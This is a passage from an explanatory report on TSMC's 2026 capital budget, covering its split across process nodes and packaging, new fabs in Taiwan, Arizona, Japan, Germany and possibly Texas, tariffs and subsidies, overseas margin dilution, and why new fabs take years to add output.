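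Some coverage made the promise sound more specific than it was. RTÉ reported that capital spending would increase "significantly" in 2028 and 2029, but in the transcript that TSMC corrected after the call, Wei was talking about capacity in those years. TSMC gave no capex figure for any year after 2026, so it could cut back, as it had been forced to do with its 2022 budget, without breaking a public promise.

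## How the budget divides between chipmaking, packaging and other uses

In January, TSMC gave only a rough breakdown of its 2026 budget. It expected 70% to 80% to go to advanced process technologies, about 10% to specialty technologies, and 10% to 20% to "advanced packaging, testing, mask making and others". Specialty technologies are processes for particular uses, such as image sensors and car chips, mostly on older nodes. Advanced packaging joins several chips, such as a processor and its memory, close together in one unit. A mask is the plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip.

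Huang repeated the percentages when he raised the budget in July, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

| Use | Share | At $52–56 billion (January) | At $60–64 billion (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced process technologies | 70–80% | $36.4–44.8 billion | $42.0–51.2 billion |
| Specialty technologies | about 10% | $5.2–5.6 billion | $6.0–6.4 billion |
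| Advanced packaging, testing, masks and others | 10–20% | $5.2–11.2 billion | $6.0–12.8 billion |

TSMC kept the larger budget in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Huang gave no new split in his prepared remarks that day, according to the Chinese transcript in 张's *台积电法说会* (2026).

The top amounts in a column can't all occur together, because the shares have to add up to 100%. With specialty technologies at about 10%, packaging, testing and masks can reach 20% only if advanced nodes get 70%. The two wide ranges therefore describe one uncertainty, which is how TSMC will divide the other 90% or so of its budget between those two categories. In the middle of the July range, ten percentage points of the budget equal $6.2 billion.

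TSMC had planned to spend about 70% of its 2025 budget on advanced nodes and 10% to 20% on each of the other two groups, according to The Motley Fool's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). It spent $40.9 billion that year, so advanced nodes would have received roughly $29 billion. The January budget therefore raised that sum by 27% to 56%. Specialty spending could have risen or fallen, since 10% to 20% of the 2025 total is $4.1 billion to $8.2 billion.

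TSMC is using its specialty budget for image-sensor capacity in Japan and for car and industrial chips in Germany. In July, Wei said older nodes were short of capacity only where AI data centers need them, mainly for power-management chips and sensors. TSMC is winding down two old fabs that use smaller wafers and plans to use the space to support its newest nodes. Nodes older than N7 still brought in 26% of wafer revenue in 2025. That is much more than their share of new spending, probably because they run largely on tools that TSMC bought long ago.

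### What the money for advanced nodes buys

TSMC counts N7 and everything newer as advanced, but the advanced fabs it announced in 2026 were all for N3 or later nodes.

| Node | Start of volume production | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| N3 | late 2022 | last generation with fin-shaped transistors |
| N2 | late 2025 | first generation with nanosheet transistors |
| N2P | planned for second half of 2026 | faster, lower-power version of N2 |
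| A16 | planned for second half of 2026 | N2 family, with power wiring on the back of the wafer |
| A14 | planned for 2028 | second generation of nanosheets |
| A13 and A12 | planned for 2029 | smaller version of A14, and A14 with power wiring on the back |

Capacity is growing fastest at N2, which brought in 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third. In July, Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs recalled a TSMC chart showing N2-family capacity growing by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, which would nearly triple it in two years. Wei told her the figure was now higher. In October he expected the family's annual capacity to more than double in 2027 alone.

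A16 belongs to this family. In most chips, power wires and signal wires share limited space on the front of the wafer. A16 moves the power wires to the back. TSMC recommends it for high-performance chips with dense, complicated wiring, which describes many AI processors.

By October 2026 TSMC had begun preparing capacity for A14, although the process will bring in no significant revenue before 2028. A14 chips should run 10% to 15% faster than N2 chips at the same power, or use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed. TSMC plans risk production (early output before the process is fully proven) for 2027.

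### Why each new node needs more capital

Huang attributed the rising cost of capacity to increasingly expensive tools and complex processes. The move from N3 to N2 adds complexity because it changes the transistor, a switch in which a part called the gate controls the current through a channel. At N3, the channel is a thin upright fin, and the gate covers three of its sides. At N2, the channel is a stack of flat silicon sheets, and the gate surrounds each one, which gives better control and wastes less power.

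The nanosheets are harder to make. The fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, cuts them into narrow stacks, etches out the silicon-germanium, and then fills the gaps with gate material in layers a few atoms thick. For A16, the fab must also attach the finished front of the wafer to a support, thin the wafer from behind, and build wiring on the back.

Extra steps cost money even if no tool gets more expensive. Suppose that an etching tool can handle 60,000 wafer visits a month. If every wafer visits it 30 times, the tool supports 2,000 wafers a month. If a new node needs 36 visits, it supports only 1,667, so the fab must buy 20% more of these tools to keep its output the same. If each tool also costs 10% more, the two increases multiply:

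$$1.20 \times 1.10 = 1.32$$

The fab would pay 32% more for the same capacity, or get 24% less capacity for the same money. These numbers are invented, since TSMC gives no dollar figure for either node. BCG found that each major node has historically added 5% to 15% more mask layers, which is a rough starting point for estimating the growth in steps. That range probably understates the change at N2, because much of the work on nanosheets is depositing and etching material, which a count of mask layers only partly reflects.

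Wei plans to adopt ASML's expensive new lithography machines only in 2030, so they don't explain the cost of N2 or of the first A14 fabs. In July he said TSMC was still working with ASML to make the machines cheap and mature enough for manufacturing.

In July, Wei gave inflation as the second reason for the higher budget, after demand, saying that TSMC was now buying tools at inflated prices. AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026), a summary of the October call, also mentions rising material and labor costs, though management still tied most of the spending to long-term demand. TSMC has not said how much of the $8 billion it added in July is due to inflation, so part of it may cover higher prices rather than extra capacity.

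A more expensive wafer can still be better value if it holds more transistors. A14 should fit nearly 20% more transistors than N2 into the same area. The capital cost per transistor would stay about the same if A14 capacity cost 20% more per thousand wafers, and would rise by about 8% if it cost 30% more. Sunny Lin of UBS observed in January that the cost per transistor had stopped falling after N5. Wei didn't dispute this, but replied that performance had improved by more than cost, so customers still got better value. That seems a fair answer for AI chips, whose buyers care a lot about electricity use, but it's weaker for cheap products that don't need the extra performance.

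### Enlarging N3 after it had reached its target

In April, on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that the company had historically stopped adding capacity to a node once it reached its target, but would now equip three more fabs for N3, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. In October it added another N3 fab in Taiwan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028.

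Of the fabs in the April announcement, the Arizona building was already complete, and work on the Japanese one had started before TSMC chose N3 for it. The new fab in Taiwan was the clearest case of TSMC building extra space for a node that was already more than three years old.

The old habit made sense when customers moved on quickly. Lin said that revenue from a new node used to peak in its second or third year, so tools added later would have arrived as demand was fading. She said revenue now keeps rising into the fourth or fifth year. Wei explained that second and third waves of customers now adopt a node after the first. N3 chips go into phones, cars and connected devices as well as AI processors. TSMC also uses N3 to make the base dies of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the control chips beneath the stacked memory chips. But when Haas Liu of Bank of America asked which uses had justified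 the expansion, Wei named only high-performance computing and AI.

TSMC also gets more wafers for each dollar it spends on N3 than on N2. It can get some N3 wafers for even less by converting N5 tools, as it continues to do in Taiwan, but each converted tool reduces N5 output.

The new tools may outlast demand for N3. Tools that enter service in 2028 will be depreciated until 2033, more than ten years after N3 entered production. The precedents are mixed. N5 still brought in 28% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but N7 had idle lines in 2022 and 2023. TSMC could later use spare N7 and N5 capacity to help with N3, but Wei's list of nodes that support one another this way stops at N3, so N3 tools may be harder to redeploy if demand falls.

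Expansion also delays some of the profit. Huang expected N3's gross margin to reach the company average in the second half of 2026, and said that margins on earlier nodes had generally become very high once their tools were fully depreciated. The first N3 tools will be fully depreciated around 2027, according to Liu, but depreciation on the new fabs will begin at about the same time.

### How CoWoS works

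A finished N3 wafer is not yet an AI accelerator. TSMC's main method of turning one into the other is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". In outline, it works like this:

1. TSMC tests the processor chips on the finished wafer, cuts them apart and keeps the good ones. Memory makers supply stacks of HBM.
2. On another wafer, TSMC makes interposers, thin layers with very fine wiring that will connect the chips. Some versions are solid silicon, while others set small silicon bridges in a cheaper material.
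3. Machines place the processors and memory stacks side by side on this second wafer and join them to the wiring through thousands of tiny solder bumps. This is the "chip on wafer" stage.
4. The packaging line fills the gaps with resin, thins the wafer from behind and adds larger bumps for the outside connections.
5. It cuts the wafer into separate modules and mounts each on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board, before adding a lid to spread the heat and testing the finished package.

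AI chips need advanced packaging because they must fetch large amounts of data from memory, and a processor can sit idle until the data arrives. A stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has 1,024 or more data connections, compared with 64 on an ordinary memory module, and sits right next to the processor instead of some distance away on the circuit board. Fitting so many connections into so little space requires very fine wiring, and keeping them short saves power.

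CoWoS also gets around a limit on chip size. A standard advanced lithography machine can print an area of at most 26 by 33 millimeters at once, about 8.6 square centimeters, which the industry calls one reticle. A designer who wants a larger processor has to combine several chips, and every additional processor needs more memory beside it, so packages keep growing. By October 2026, TSMC was producing five-reticle packages, which Wei believed no other company could do, and developing nine- and fourteen-reticle versions.

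Large packages use up packaging capacity quickly. A square package of five reticles would measure about 6.6 centimeters on each side, and at most a dozen fit on a 30-centimeter wafer. A package of fourteen reticles would measure 11 centimeters on each side, and only three fit. The package area is 2.8 times as large, but the number per wafer falls by three-quarters because large squares leave much of a round wafer unused. Packaging capacity counted in wafers can therefore grow fast while the number of finished packages barely rises, although each package provides more computing power.

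Rectangular panels would waste less space, and TSMC is developing a method that uses them, called CoPoS ("chip on panel on substrate"). It had a pilot line under way in 2026, and Wei estimated in July that the method needed about another year to mature. He presented it mainly as a way to lower costs, and CoWoS remained customers' first choice in October. Large packages would still tend to warp on panels, because their materials expand by different amounts as they heat up, and warping can break the connections near the edges. Wei called mechanical stress "a very tough challenge" in April.

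### How packaging limits chip sales

A customer can't use a processor chip until someone has packaged it, so the scarcest part sets the number of accelerators TSMC's customers can ship:

$$\text{accelerators} = \min(\text{sets of processor chips},\ \text{sets of memory stacks},\ \text{packaging slots})$$

If TSMC made enough wafers for one million accelerators but its customers could find packaging for only 800,000, a fifth of the processor chips would wait in storage, or TSMC would make fewer wafers. A modest investment in packaging, unlike another wafer fab, would ease the shortage and let TSMC sell more wafers, which bring in far more revenue than packaging does.

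Wei said in July 2026 that a shortage of packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed packaging from rivals such as Intel because it would help TSMC sell wafers. TSMC was also working with outside packaging companies and, according to AlphaSense, had a deal with the chipmaker GlobalFoundries. But wafers were scarce too, so more packaging alone would not have ended the shortage.

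Packaging brought in about 8% of TSMC's revenue in 2024, or about $7 billion, and slightly over 10% in 2025, or a little over $12 billion. Packaging revenue therefore grew roughly 70%, about twice as fast as the company's total revenue. For 2026, Huang expected packaging's share to be a low-teens percentage. If that means 12% to 14%, and total revenue grows by the 44% that TSMC forecast in October, packaging will bring in $21 billion to $25 billion.

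Yu said in July that packaging needs less capital per dollar of revenue than wafer production does. For this to hold in 2026, packaging's share of capex would have to be smaller than its share of revenue, which is in the low teens as a percentage. Outsiders can't check her claim, because the published capex range of 10% to 20% extends above and below that level and includes testing and masks. Even a higher share wouldn't refute it, because a business growing this fast has to spend ahead of its sales.

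### What the split leaves out

Yu asked TSMC to report packaging as a separate item. Wei answered that the company needed flexibility because it spends more on whichever tools are the bottleneck, sometimes in wafer production and sometimes in packaging. For example, some customers' products had turned out to need much more testing, so TSMC had to buy more testers.

The need for testers follows from the way packages are built. Suppose that a package contains twelve parts and that each has a 99% chance of working. The chance that all twelve work is

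$$0.99^{12} \approx 0.89$$

About one package in nine would contain a faulty part, and the good chips around it might be lost too. If better testing before assembly raises each part's chance of working to 99.9%, only about one package in eighty would contain a faulty part. This testing becomes more valuable as packages hold more parts.

Wei's answer is a good reason for not forecasting an exact figure in January, but a much weaker one for not publishing TSMC's actual packaging spending after the year ends. Huang said in January that packaging used to take less than 10% of capex. The current 10% to 20% also covers masks and other items, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much packaging spending has grown.

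The split also gives no amounts for individual nodes, which would be hard to interpret anyway because TSMC moves tools between nodes. A tool bought for N5 may now be making N3 wafers. The split also doesn't separate spending on buildings from spending on tools, or AI chips from phone chips, which often come from the same fabs. Anyone estimating how many more accelerators the 2026 budget will eventually produce has to guess all of these amounts. The guess about packaging matters most in the short run. On a $60 billion budget, TSMC could spend either $6 billion or $12 billion on packaging, testing and masks and still be within its stated range.

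## Where the new factories are: Taiwan, Arizona, Japan and Germany

On its earnings calls, TSMC divides the yearly budget by use but not by country, so the calls don't show how much of the 2026 money is going to Arizona and how much to Taiwan. Investment approvals by Taiwan's economics ministry allow a crude estimate of the American share. The $44 billion the ministry had approved for the United States by September 2026 equals roughly a fifth of TSMC's worldwide capex since the start of 2021. The true share could be lower, because TSMC may not have spent all the approved money, or higher, because it can also pay for its American factories with grants, bonds and revenue from its fab there.

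Most of the planned fabs are also in Taiwan. Over the next several years, TSMC will build 13 fabs for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and another five or six abroad, according to the October transcript in 张. Cailian Press reported that senior vice president Cliff Hou gave the same figures at an industry forum in September and said TSMC used to build only four or five fabs at a time.

Accounts of the October call disagree on how many fabs are under way. 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* (2026) reports nearly 25, while the transcript in 张 gives nearly 20. The lower figure is probably right, since 13 plus five or six is 18 or 19. Taiwan's share of the fabs differs from its share of the spending because a packaging plant needs less capital than a wafer fab.

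### The main projects

The dates below for N2, the new N3 fabs and Kumamoto come from the October call. Those for the later Arizona fabs and Dresden come from older sources.

| Site | Technology | Stage | Start of volume production | Change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | N2 | output climbing at several fabs | late 2025 | none |
| Tainan, Taiwan | N3 | on schedule | first half of 2027 | none |
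| Tainan, additional fab | N3 | announced in October 2026 | first half of 2028 | new project |
| Arizona, fab 1 | N4, a version of N5 | in production | late 2024 | none recent |
| Arizona, fab 2 | N3 | building complete, tools going in | third quarter of 2027 | first planned for 2026, delayed to 2028, then moved forward |
| Arizona, fab 3 | N2 and A16 | under construction | by 2030 in the original plan | TSMC later promised to go faster |
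| Arizona, fab 4 and first packaging plant | N2 family; advanced packaging | applying for permits in January 2026 | no date given in January | none |
| Kumamoto, Japan, fab 2 | N3 | under construction | 2028 | first planned for 2027, with an older node |
| Dresden, Germany | older nodes for cars and industry | under construction | end of 2027 in the original plan | TSMC later tied the pace to demand |

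In December 2022, TSMC scheduled production at its second Arizona fab to start in 2026, and in 2024 it pushed the start back to 2028. In January, TSMC (2026) moved the start up to the second half of 2027, and in October it narrowed the date to the third quarter. The gain since January is small, and the fab will still open later than first planned, but in a shortage even a few months of extra output can bring in a lot of revenue.

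The plan for the second Kumamoto fab has changed more. TSMC first intended it to make chips about two generations older than N3. In January, TSMC had begun construction but would not commit to a technology or a production date. By April it had chosen N3. Production will start later than first planned, but the fab will now make chips that AI customers want.

The Dresden fab will not add to the supply of AI accelerators. TSMC owns 70% of it, and the German companies Bosch and Infineon and the Dutch chipmaker NXP own 10% each. All three partners sell chips to carmakers.

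### The Arizona pledge and the yearly budget

TSMC has raised its pledge for Arizona four times.

| Announced | Total pledge | What TSMC added |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | one fab |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | a second fab |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | a third fab |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | three fabs, two packaging plants and a research center |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | several N2-or-newer fabs and more packaging plants |

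In October 2025, well before the last increase, Wei signaled that TSMC would expand its Arizona investment beyond $165 billion and bring N2 there sooner, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. By January the company had bought a second large plot near the first.

Wei announced the extra $100 billion on the July call and told Sunny Lin of UBS that it meant "probably additional four or more fabs", a count he confirmed included packaging plants. Mehdi Hosseini of Susquehanna asked whether TSMC would spend the money over three years or five. Wei answered that the company had a plan but no firm schedule, because the pace depended on the market and on customers' demand.

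The pledge has no schedule, so it is compatible with almost any yearly figure. If TSMC has spent exactly the $44 billion that the ministry approved, $221 billion of the pledge remains. Spread evenly over five years, that would be $44 billion a year, or 71% of the midpoint of the raised 2026 budget, and over ten years it would be $22 billion a year, or 36%. TSMC could also slow down after two years and spend less than either amount.

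On its July call, TSMC announced both the extra $100 billion pledge and an $8 billion increase in its 2026 budget, so the two are easy to confuse. Some of the $8 billion may be for Arizona, but TSMC did not say so. The 2026 budget already includes any part of the pledge that TSMC spends that year.

### Tariffs, the trade agreement and subsidies

Wei attributed the July pledge to demand from American customers and support from federal, state and city governments. President Trump had also applied pressure in August 2025 by threatening a tariff of about 100% on imported chips, with an exemption for companies that build in the United States.

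The trade agreement of 15 January 2026 turned that threat into specific rules. It cut the general US tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%, but this mattered little to TSMC because Washington had left most chips out of that tariff while it prepared a separate one. According to the US Commerce Department, a Taiwanese company building a fab in the United States can import chips equal to up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity free of the chip tariff during construction, and up to 1.5 times its capacity once the fab is finished.

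A company building a fab with a planned capacity of 20,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 50,000 wafers a month without the chip tariff during construction, and 30,000 after completion. The allowance thus rewards a company for starting fabs and for always having another one under construction. The strength of the incentive depends on the tariff the company would otherwise pay, which the US government can change.

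Taiwan also promised $250 billion of direct investment in the United States by its companies. That total includes the $100 billion TSMC pledged in March 2025, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, so adding the two figures would count TSMC's pledge twice.

Governments have also offered money. In November 2024 the US government awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans for Arizona. A tax credit, which Congress raised from 25% to 35% in 2025, is probably worth more. It covers buildings and tools at chip plants whose construction begins by the end of 2026, which gives companies a reason to break ground early. Japan promised up to ¥1.2 trillion (about $8 billion) for the two Kumamoto fabs before TSMC switched the second to N3, and Germany promised about €5 billion for Dresden.

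The credit could more than cover the extra cost of building in America. In the Semiconductor Digest example, a fab that costs $10 billion in Taiwan costs $12 billion in the United States. If all $12 billion qualified, the credit would be $4.2 billion, reducing the net cost to $7.8 billion. In practice, some spending won't qualify, and Taiwan has its own tax incentives. Still, the example suggests that construction costs alone are not a strong reason for TSMC to stay out of Arizona.

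Customer demand and government pressure both encouraged TSMC to expand in America, so it is hard to say how much of that expansion is due to politics. Wei said in July that TSMC was also moving as fast as possible on its new fabs in Taiwan and Japan. Tariffs and subsidies therefore probably influenced where TSMC built more than how much it spent in total.

### Texas and the Terafab talks

In October Wei confirmed that TSMC was looking at American sites outside Arizona. "Texas is one," he said, and TSMC had sent teams there, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk*.

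A more specific plan appeared six weeks later. *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026) describes a TSMC filing for a $22.6 billion project in Brazos County, with local tax breaks. The fab would make chips at N2 or a newer node from 2031 and have its own mask shop. Tools and equipment account for $14 billion, or 62% of the total. The remaining 38% is slightly more than construction's 35% share at Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas.

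Most of the $14 billion falls in 2030, so the Texas plan explains very little of the 2026 budget. The plan isn't a firm commitment either, since a company asking for tax breaks has good reason to keep considering other sites. Mencinger (2026), in *TSMC considers Texas for new $22B plant as Arizona waits in wings*, reports that additional expansion in Arizona is a low priority for now. This seems to refer to growth beyond the fabs TSMC has already planned, because in October the company was still speeding up its second fab there. TSMC made the $265 billion pledge for Arizona alone, so a Texas fab would be additional spending unless the company moved some of that money.

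The site is one county away from the proposed location of Terafab, a plant where Elon Musk's companies want to make chips for Tesla's cars and humanoid robots, and for AI data centers in space. ABC News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026) reported that TSMC was open to collaborating with them. On the October call, Wei said the two sides were discussing whether TSMC could use some of Terafab's capacity. He left open who would own it, but insisted that TSMC would have to run any fab it took part in.

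That condition conflicts with what Musk wants. *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기* (박, 2026) reports that a week earlier he had told Reuters that his companies would build and run Terafab themselves and that TSMC could sublease part of it. He also plans to modify standard tools to process more wafers and to build custom ones for bottlenecks. People in the industry told 박 that chipmakers fear giving away manufacturing know-how to a customer who could later compete with them. Wei didn't mention this fear on the call, but it would explain his condition.

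A deal could give TSMC finished buildings sooner than it could construct them, and if Musk's companies paid for the plant, TSMC's capex would be lower. The project has other possible partners. Intel announced in April that it was joining, and Bloomberg reported that the Terafab team had asked Samsung for help.

### Why overseas fabs lower TSMC's margin

TSMC's overseas fabs lower its gross margin, an effect the company reports in percentage points as margin dilution. In July, Huang repeated a forecast that the dilution would be 2 to 3 points in the early years and 3 to 4 points later. In October, he put it at close to 2 points for all of 2026.

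Higher construction costs in the United States add only modestly to yearly depreciation. In the Semiconductor Digest example, all of the extra cost is in the building, which TSMC depreciates much more slowly than tools. If two-thirds of the building cost goes on electrical and air systems, yearly depreciation in the first five years is about $1.93 billion in the United States and $1.77 billion in Taiwan, a difference of 9%. Grants and tax credits reduce the difference further.

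The rest of the gap comes from running the fabs. Wages are higher in Arizona, and TSMC has to ship in some chemicals and parts that its suppliers in Taiwan make near its fabs. In Hsinchu or Tainan, several large fabs can share engineers, spare parts and suppliers, and TSMC can move work between them. A single fab in a new place has to cover many of these fixed costs alone, before it reaches full output. This is one reason TSMC wants a large cluster in Arizona instead of a few scattered fabs.

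Customers pay part of the difference. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona fab would cost AMD between 5% and 20% more. This price doesn't reveal TSMC's costs, but it suggests that buyers will accept a moderate premium for American-made chips.

Dilution depends both on how profitable the overseas fabs are and on how large they are compared with the rest of the company:

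$$\text{dilution} = \text{overseas share of revenue} \times (\text{margin in Taiwan} - \text{margin overseas})$$

If overseas fabs bring in 6% of revenue at a gross margin of 35%, while the fabs in Taiwan earn 68%, the overseas fabs dilute the company's gross margin by 0.06 × 33, or about 2 points. If the overseas share doubles to 12% and the overseas margin improves to 40%, dilution rises to 3.4 points, even though each overseas fab has become more profitable. These inputs are invented, but they show why Huang can promise better cost control in Arizona and still forecast more dilution.

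By the same arithmetic, the figure falls when Taiwan grows quickly. Huang attributed the lower 2026 figure to cost improvements and the company's larger overall scale, so some of the improvement came from a bigger total rather than cheaper production abroad.

TSMC has overestimated this dilution before. In October 2025, it cut its forecast for that year from 2–3 points to 1–2 points. The later forecast of 3–4 points may also be too high, but it has a solid basis, since depreciation on the second Arizona fab begins in 2027 and more fabs will follow.

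If revenue grows 44% in 2026, to about $176 billion, 2 points of gross margin dilution will cost TSMC roughly $3.5 billion of gross profit a year, and 3 to 4 points would cost $5.3 billion to $7.0 billion. TSMC can easily bear either amount, because its gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter, against a long-term target of 56% or higher. Huang expected the start-up of N2 to take 3 to 4 points off the margin in the second half of 2026, more than all the overseas fabs together. N2 dilution should fade as the node matures, but some of the extra cost of operating in Arizona is likely to remain.

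### Secure supply and Taiwan's fear of losing the industry

For TSMC's customers, the main reason to have chips made in Arizona is to reduce risk. Most of the world's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, which China claims and could blockade or invade. Earthquakes are a smaller but more frequent danger, and one in January 2025 cost TSMC about NT$5.3 billion after insurance. Wei said in January that customers value "geographic flexibility", and the premium that AMD pays suggests he is right.

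Taiwan's power supply is also a practical reason to build abroad. TSMC already uses about 9% of the island's electricity, and in January, when an analyst asked about electricity for AI, Wei said Taiwan's supply was his first worry.

The overseas factories so far offer only partial protection against a disruption in Taiwan. AI processors made in Arizona still need advanced packaging, and until packaging plants open there, most have to be shipped to Taiwan for it. TSMC also develops its new nodes in Taiwan. If the island were cut off, the Arizona fabs could keep using their existing technology as long as they could get materials and spare parts, but they would struggle to move to the next node. Their output would also be far too small to replace Taiwan's.

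Critics in Taiwan see the same expansion as a loss. They worry about jobs and suppliers, and about the "silicon shield", the idea that the world's dependence on Taiwanese chips discourages China from attacking and gives the United States a reason to help. In their view, each advanced fab in Arizona makes Taiwan a little easier to abandon. After the March 2025 pledge, former president Ma Ying-jeou accused the government of selling TSMC to win Trump's favor.

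American officials have added to this fear. Lutnick proposed in September 2025 that the United States make half the chips it needs, and in January 2026 he spoke of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, who led the trade negotiations, called the 40% goal impossible. Taiwan has a rule meant to keep TSMC's overseas technology about two generations behind its best technology in Taiwan.

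TSMC's building plans don't suggest that Taiwan is losing its chip industry. About 70% of the planned fabs are in Taiwan, including the first ones for A14, and Taiwan's capacity is growing even if its share of the total falls. The concern that a smaller share would weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield" is harder to dismiss. Wei said in 2025 that Arizona would eventually hold about 30% of TSMC's capacity at N2 and newer nodes, and that was before the extra $100 billion and the search for a site in Texas. If the shield works at all, it depends on how badly the United States would suffer without Taiwan's chips, and having 30% or more of that capacity in the United States would make the loss considerably easier to survive.

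## Why a new fab adds no output for years

On TSMC's January call, Brett Simpson of Arete Research asked whether the $52 billion to $56 billion budget would bring supply and demand for AI chips closer to balance in 2027. Wei replied that a new fab takes two to three years to build, so the contribution of the 2026 spending to supply would be "almost none" that year and "a little bit" in 2027. TSMC was spending the money to increase supply in 2028 and 2029.

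A fab that TSMC began at the start of 2026 would enter volume production in 2028 or 2029. On TSMC's April call, Wei said that a fab then needs another one to two years to go from its first commercial output to full capacity. The fab would therefore reach full output between 2029 and 2031.

On TSMC's July call, Wei gave a longer figure of five to seven years for A14, but that includes developing the process. A new N3 fab doesn't require most of this work because the process already exists.

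### From permits to full output

Wei's figures are totals, and only the ramp time in this table comes from him. The other durations are rough norms for a large fab and vary a lot between sites.

| Stage | Rough duration | What can happen at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Land, permits and design | 6 months to 2 years | early talks with toolmakers |
| Building and cleanroom | 1 to 2 years | tool orders, customers' chip design |
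| Tool orders and delivery | 6 to 18 months | construction |
| Installing the first production line | 3 to 6 months | finishing other parts of the cleanroom |
| Qualification, including the first wafers | 3 to 6 months | installing more tools |
| Ramp | 1 to 2 years | building the next fab |

Qualification means running test wafers until each tool, and then the whole line, makes chips that meet the specification.

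Ordering tools while the building is still going up saves the most time. Suppose permits take 9 months, construction 18, tool delivery 12, and installation and qualification 5 each. Done one after another, these stages would take 49 months. If the tools arrive just as the cleanroom is ready, the total falls to 37 months. The risk is that TSMC has to commit to the tools, the most expensive part of the fab, at least a year before it can use them.

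Late tool deliveries can undo the saving, as TSMC found in 2022. In July 2026, Huang said he foresaw no bottlenecks to the expansion plan. By October, according to the transcript in 张, he acknowledged that tool supply was tight but said TSMC had been working with its suppliers well in advance.

Customers design chips for a new process while the fab is under construction, because the design work takes about as long as building the fab. If they waited until the fab was finished, its tools would sit idle for years.

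TSMC was applying for permits for its fourth Arizona fab in January 2026 and had begun preparing the site by July, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). It had already started building the third fab by January, and Chen reports that the first tools will arrive in September 2027. That is at least 20 months from the start of construction to the first tool, near or above the top of the range in the table.

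### Why the last stages are slow

More workers and money can speed up construction to a point, but they do much less to speed up wafer processing, because each layer sits on the one below and the steps have to be done in order. A common rule of thumb is 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer, including time spent waiting for tools. At that rate, a process with 80 layers takes about three to four months, and advanced packaging adds several weeks.

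N2 shows the resulting delay. It entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025 but had no visible share of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, when N3, N5 and N7 accounted for all of the 74% of wafer revenue that came from advanced nodes. TSMC (2026) first reported a share for N2 in the second quarter, at 3%.

Meanwhile, TSMC's stock of unfinished wafers was growing. A wafer counts as inventory from the time it enters the fab until TSMC ships it. Inventory rose from 74 days at the end of 2025 to 80 in March and 87 in June, and Huang attributed most of the increase to N2. Inventory fell to 82 days in September as shipments grew.

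The months each wafer spends in the fab also slow learning. If engineers change an early step, they may wait three months to see how it affects a finished chip, which allows only about four full rounds of trial and error a year. They can get some results sooner by testing a short part of the sequence on its own or letting a few urgent wafers skip the queues. But some defects appear only after the whole process, and a new fab has to find enough of them to raise its yield (the share of chips that work) to a profitable level.

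TSMC starts its newest node in Taiwan and reserves land there for it because, as Wei said in April, a fast ramp requires close contact with the research teams. Ramping should be easier at a fab that copies an established process. Wei said in January that defect rates at the first Arizona fab were almost equal to Taiwan's. That fab had entered volume production in late 2024, yet in July 2026 Chen still described it as ramping.

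A shortage of engineers may be another limit. Simpson had also asked whether TSMC had enough of them for its new fabs, but Wei's answer dealt only with capacity.

### Arizona's second fab

| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | TSMC announces the fab, with construction already under way and production planned for 2026 |
| 2024 | TSMC postpones production to 2028 |
| January 2026 | construction is complete; TSMC moves production up to the second half of 2027 |
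| Fourth quarter of 2026 | tools move in |
| Third quarter of 2027 | planned start of volume production |
| Second half of 2028 to second half of 2029 | full output, if the ramp takes one to two years |

The fab will have taken more than four and a half years to go from announcement to volume production, well beyond Wei's two to three. TSMC changed the schedule twice, so the total isn't a reliable measure of how fast the company can build, but it does show that a date given at the start of construction can be badly wrong.

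The building was complete at least eight months before the tools were due. Parts of the cleanroom may still not have been ready, since workers have to test the air, water and gas systems before anyone installs a sensitive machine. TSMC may also have been waiting for toolmakers in a tight market.

Once the tools begin to arrive, TSMC is allowing about three quarters for installation, qualification and the first wafers. That is fast, but TSMC has had N3 in production since 2022, its engineers can copy settings from Tainan, and there is a working fab next door. If the third Arizona fab took as long after its tools arrive in September 2027, it could start production in mid-2028, but it may well take longer because it will use newer processes.

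Most of the spending on the second fab's tools probably falls in 2026 and 2027, while TSMC largely paid for the building in earlier years. Capex for a single fab is therefore spread over five or six years. TSMC's annual figure is the sum of many such projects at different stages, so no single year's capex corresponds to a particular group of fabs.

### How revenue could grow 44%

If new fabs added almost nothing in 2026, it may seem strange that TSMC's revenue was on course to grow 44% that year, as Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reported in October. Adding the three reported quarters to the middle of TSMC's fourth-quarter forecast gives the same result:

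$$\$35.9 + \$40.2 + \$46.7 + \$53.3 \approx \$176\text{ billion}, \qquad \frac{\$176\text{ billion}}{\$122\text{ billion}} \approx 1.44$$

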